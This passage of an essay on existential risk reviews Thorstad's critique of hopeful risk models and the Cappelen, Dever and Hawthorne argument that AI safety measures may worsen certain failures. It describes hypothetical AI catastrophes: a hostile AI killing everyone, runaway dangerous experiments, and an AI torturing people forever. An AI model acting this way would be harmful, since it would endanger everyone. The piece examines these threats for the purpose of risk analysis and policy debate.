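Thorstad considers a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best arguments for a large fall in risk. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. A society that used its resources best would therefore move more and more workers from producing goods to making the world safer. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises at first and then falls exponentially towards zero, fast enough that the total risk over time stays finite.

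Thorstad doubts that the model fits the main dangers. The model treats consumption as the cause of risk, but the danger from AI or engineered viruses comes from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And countries won't necessarily spend what they should on safety, because each would rather let the others pay to protect everyone.

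A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a discussion of Thorstad's work, expects richer societies to keep buying safety until any more would cost more than it's worth. This might reduce the risk enormously. But if the last improvements are very expensive, people might stop at a small constant risk, as in the third row of the first table.

*Duration of the time of perils* quotes a more hopeful view from Carl Shulman, that the rate of catastrophes probably approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to protect them from biological threats. These are good reasons to expect less danger from known causes, but such protections would help less against an experiment whose danger nobody suspects.

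### Whether ignorance of physics keeps the hazard high

Repeating a harmless experiment under the same conditions should also be harmless, so most of the danger comes from new kinds of experiment. Suppose an AI tries ten new kinds every decade, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly. The total risk is then about 1 per cent a decade. If the AI's understanding improves enough to halve the danger of each new kind every decade, the risks add up to about 2 per cent over all time. But if the AI also works faster and doubles the number of new kinds it tries every decade, the risk stays at about 1 per cent a decade.

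Thorstad argues that people who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful new technology, and that by the same reasoning the risk should rise, because future technology will probably be far more powerful. A complete theory of physics wouldn't necessarily stop the rise, because people and AIs could keep finding dangerous consequences of laws they already knew.

An end to competition could help more, because an AI without rivals could stop running experiments that had no close precedent. The danger from such experiments would then last a limited number of years, so the total risk would be finite. The AI wouldn't have to discover which experiments were deadly, but people would have to give up the results. The agents that learn from a mentor offer less reassurance, because the total risk they add to the mentor's own can go to zero while the mentor's risk remains.

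Settling other planets may protect humanity less than some people hope. It would help a great deal if one experiment could destroy only one planet, but Thorstad points out that anything capable of killing everyone on Earth, such as a hostile AI, could probably reach Mars as well. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning before most dangers arrived, but they would have no warning of vacuum decay because it would spread at the speed of light.

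### Whether moral ignorance keeps the hazard high

The survival formula works badly for moral catastrophes, because people may live through one without noticing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain kind of simulation involves terrible suffering. If an AI runs such simulations for 1,000 years, the chance that it has done something terrible is still 10 per cent, because the same moral and psychological facts apply throughout. But if the simulations do involve suffering, the catastrophe starts at once and grows every year. The risk rises when the AI creates new kinds of minds, since each may raise an unanswered question.

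Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, such as patience, compassion and unity. Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain why this should happen quickly, or how it would reduce the risk enough. Some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most about twenty times as many people as they do. Thorstad therefore thinks unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to those in power, but the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

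People could also stop the gambling by never changing their values again. That would remove this source of risk if their values were right, but it would make any error permanent. Keeping their values open to revision lets them correct errors but also make new ones, so it is hard to say whether the total moral risk would be finite.

### The doomed climber

If failure is certain, safety measures could make it worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because with it she will climb higher before she falls and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

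Applied to AI, Cappelen and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect an AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect the AI to have reached when it first fails.
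4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

We therefore shouldn't adopt the safety measures. This argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

#### Replies and answers

Cappelen and his co-authors discuss three replies. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also requires increasing precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Even if AI strengthened protection and destruction at the same rate, chance fluctuations would sometimes make destruction stronger.

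Mitigators propose to limit the damage when an AI fails, as a net does when a climber falls. The authors don't object to developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think damage is much harder to undo than to cause, and deaths can't be undone at all. They also argue that mitigation may change when failures happen, and that the extra harm from later failures would outweigh the benefit of earlier ones. They accept that some measures might be worthwhile even if they let the climber get higher, such as handles fixed to the rock, which she could also grab as she fell.

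Other critics, whom the authors call holists, argue that people might learn from the first failure, or that AI might do enough good to outweigh it. The authors reply that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that nobody can predict the benefits with much confidence. Holists also point out that a smaller first disaster doesn't always make the world better. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first disaster larger, because the town is now attacked first, but we should obviously still save it. The authors answer that AI's case is less clear, partly because nobody can be completely sure that AI will destroy humanity. A superintelligence might ignore people, much as people mostly ignore ants.

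#### Where the argument needs certainty

Christiano's premises establish only that an AI with incomplete knowledge may cause a catastrophe, not that it will. Even a permanent risk can leave a 98 per cent chance that no catastrophe ever happens. A failure that kills 10,000 people is more likely than one that kills everyone, but it isn't certain either.

If disaster is certain, safety measures lose their main benefit, which is preventing it. Chalk can prevent a fall if the climber might reach the top, but if she is sure to fall, it can change only when she falls and from what height. Cappelen and his co-authors reply to ordinary optimists that fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, which will then be worse, but there may not be another disaster.

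Suppose that, without a safety measure, a weak AI is certain to fail and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, the AI becomes powerful enough to kill 10 million if it fails. If failure is still certain, the measure causes 9,990,000 more deaths. But if the measure also reduces the chance of failure to 1 in 2,000, the expected number of deaths is 5,000, and the measure is worth adopting. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the expected number of deaths is the same with or without the measure.

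This example also shows that part of the argument holds even if disaster isn't certain. If a safety measure makes the possible harm a thousand times as great, it must make failure less than a thousandth as likely to reduce the expected harm. Merely halving the chance of failure would leave the expected harm 500 times as great. If the risk halved every decade but the possible number of deaths doubled, the expected deaths in each decade would never fall.

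The number of deaths can't double for ever, though, because an AI can't kill more people than exist. The authors accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until a failure might be that bad. Once an AI could kill everyone, more power wouldn't make a failure deadlier, so a lower chance of failure would be a clear gain. But they suggest that an AI might do something worse than kill everyone, such as torturing people for ever, which would raise the maximum.

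People can also adopt safety measures without letting the AI become more powerful, which would make the third premise false. In the experiment case, for example, they could improve the AI's judgement and still deny it equipment that reaches untested energies. The paper mentions restrictions on hardware and bans on certain research as possible policies. Withholding the safety measures would be a poor substitute, especially in the simulation case. A weak AI that ran only a few simulations would cause less suffering than a powerful one, but nobody would notice this early failure, so it wouldn't stop the AI from becoming more powerful.
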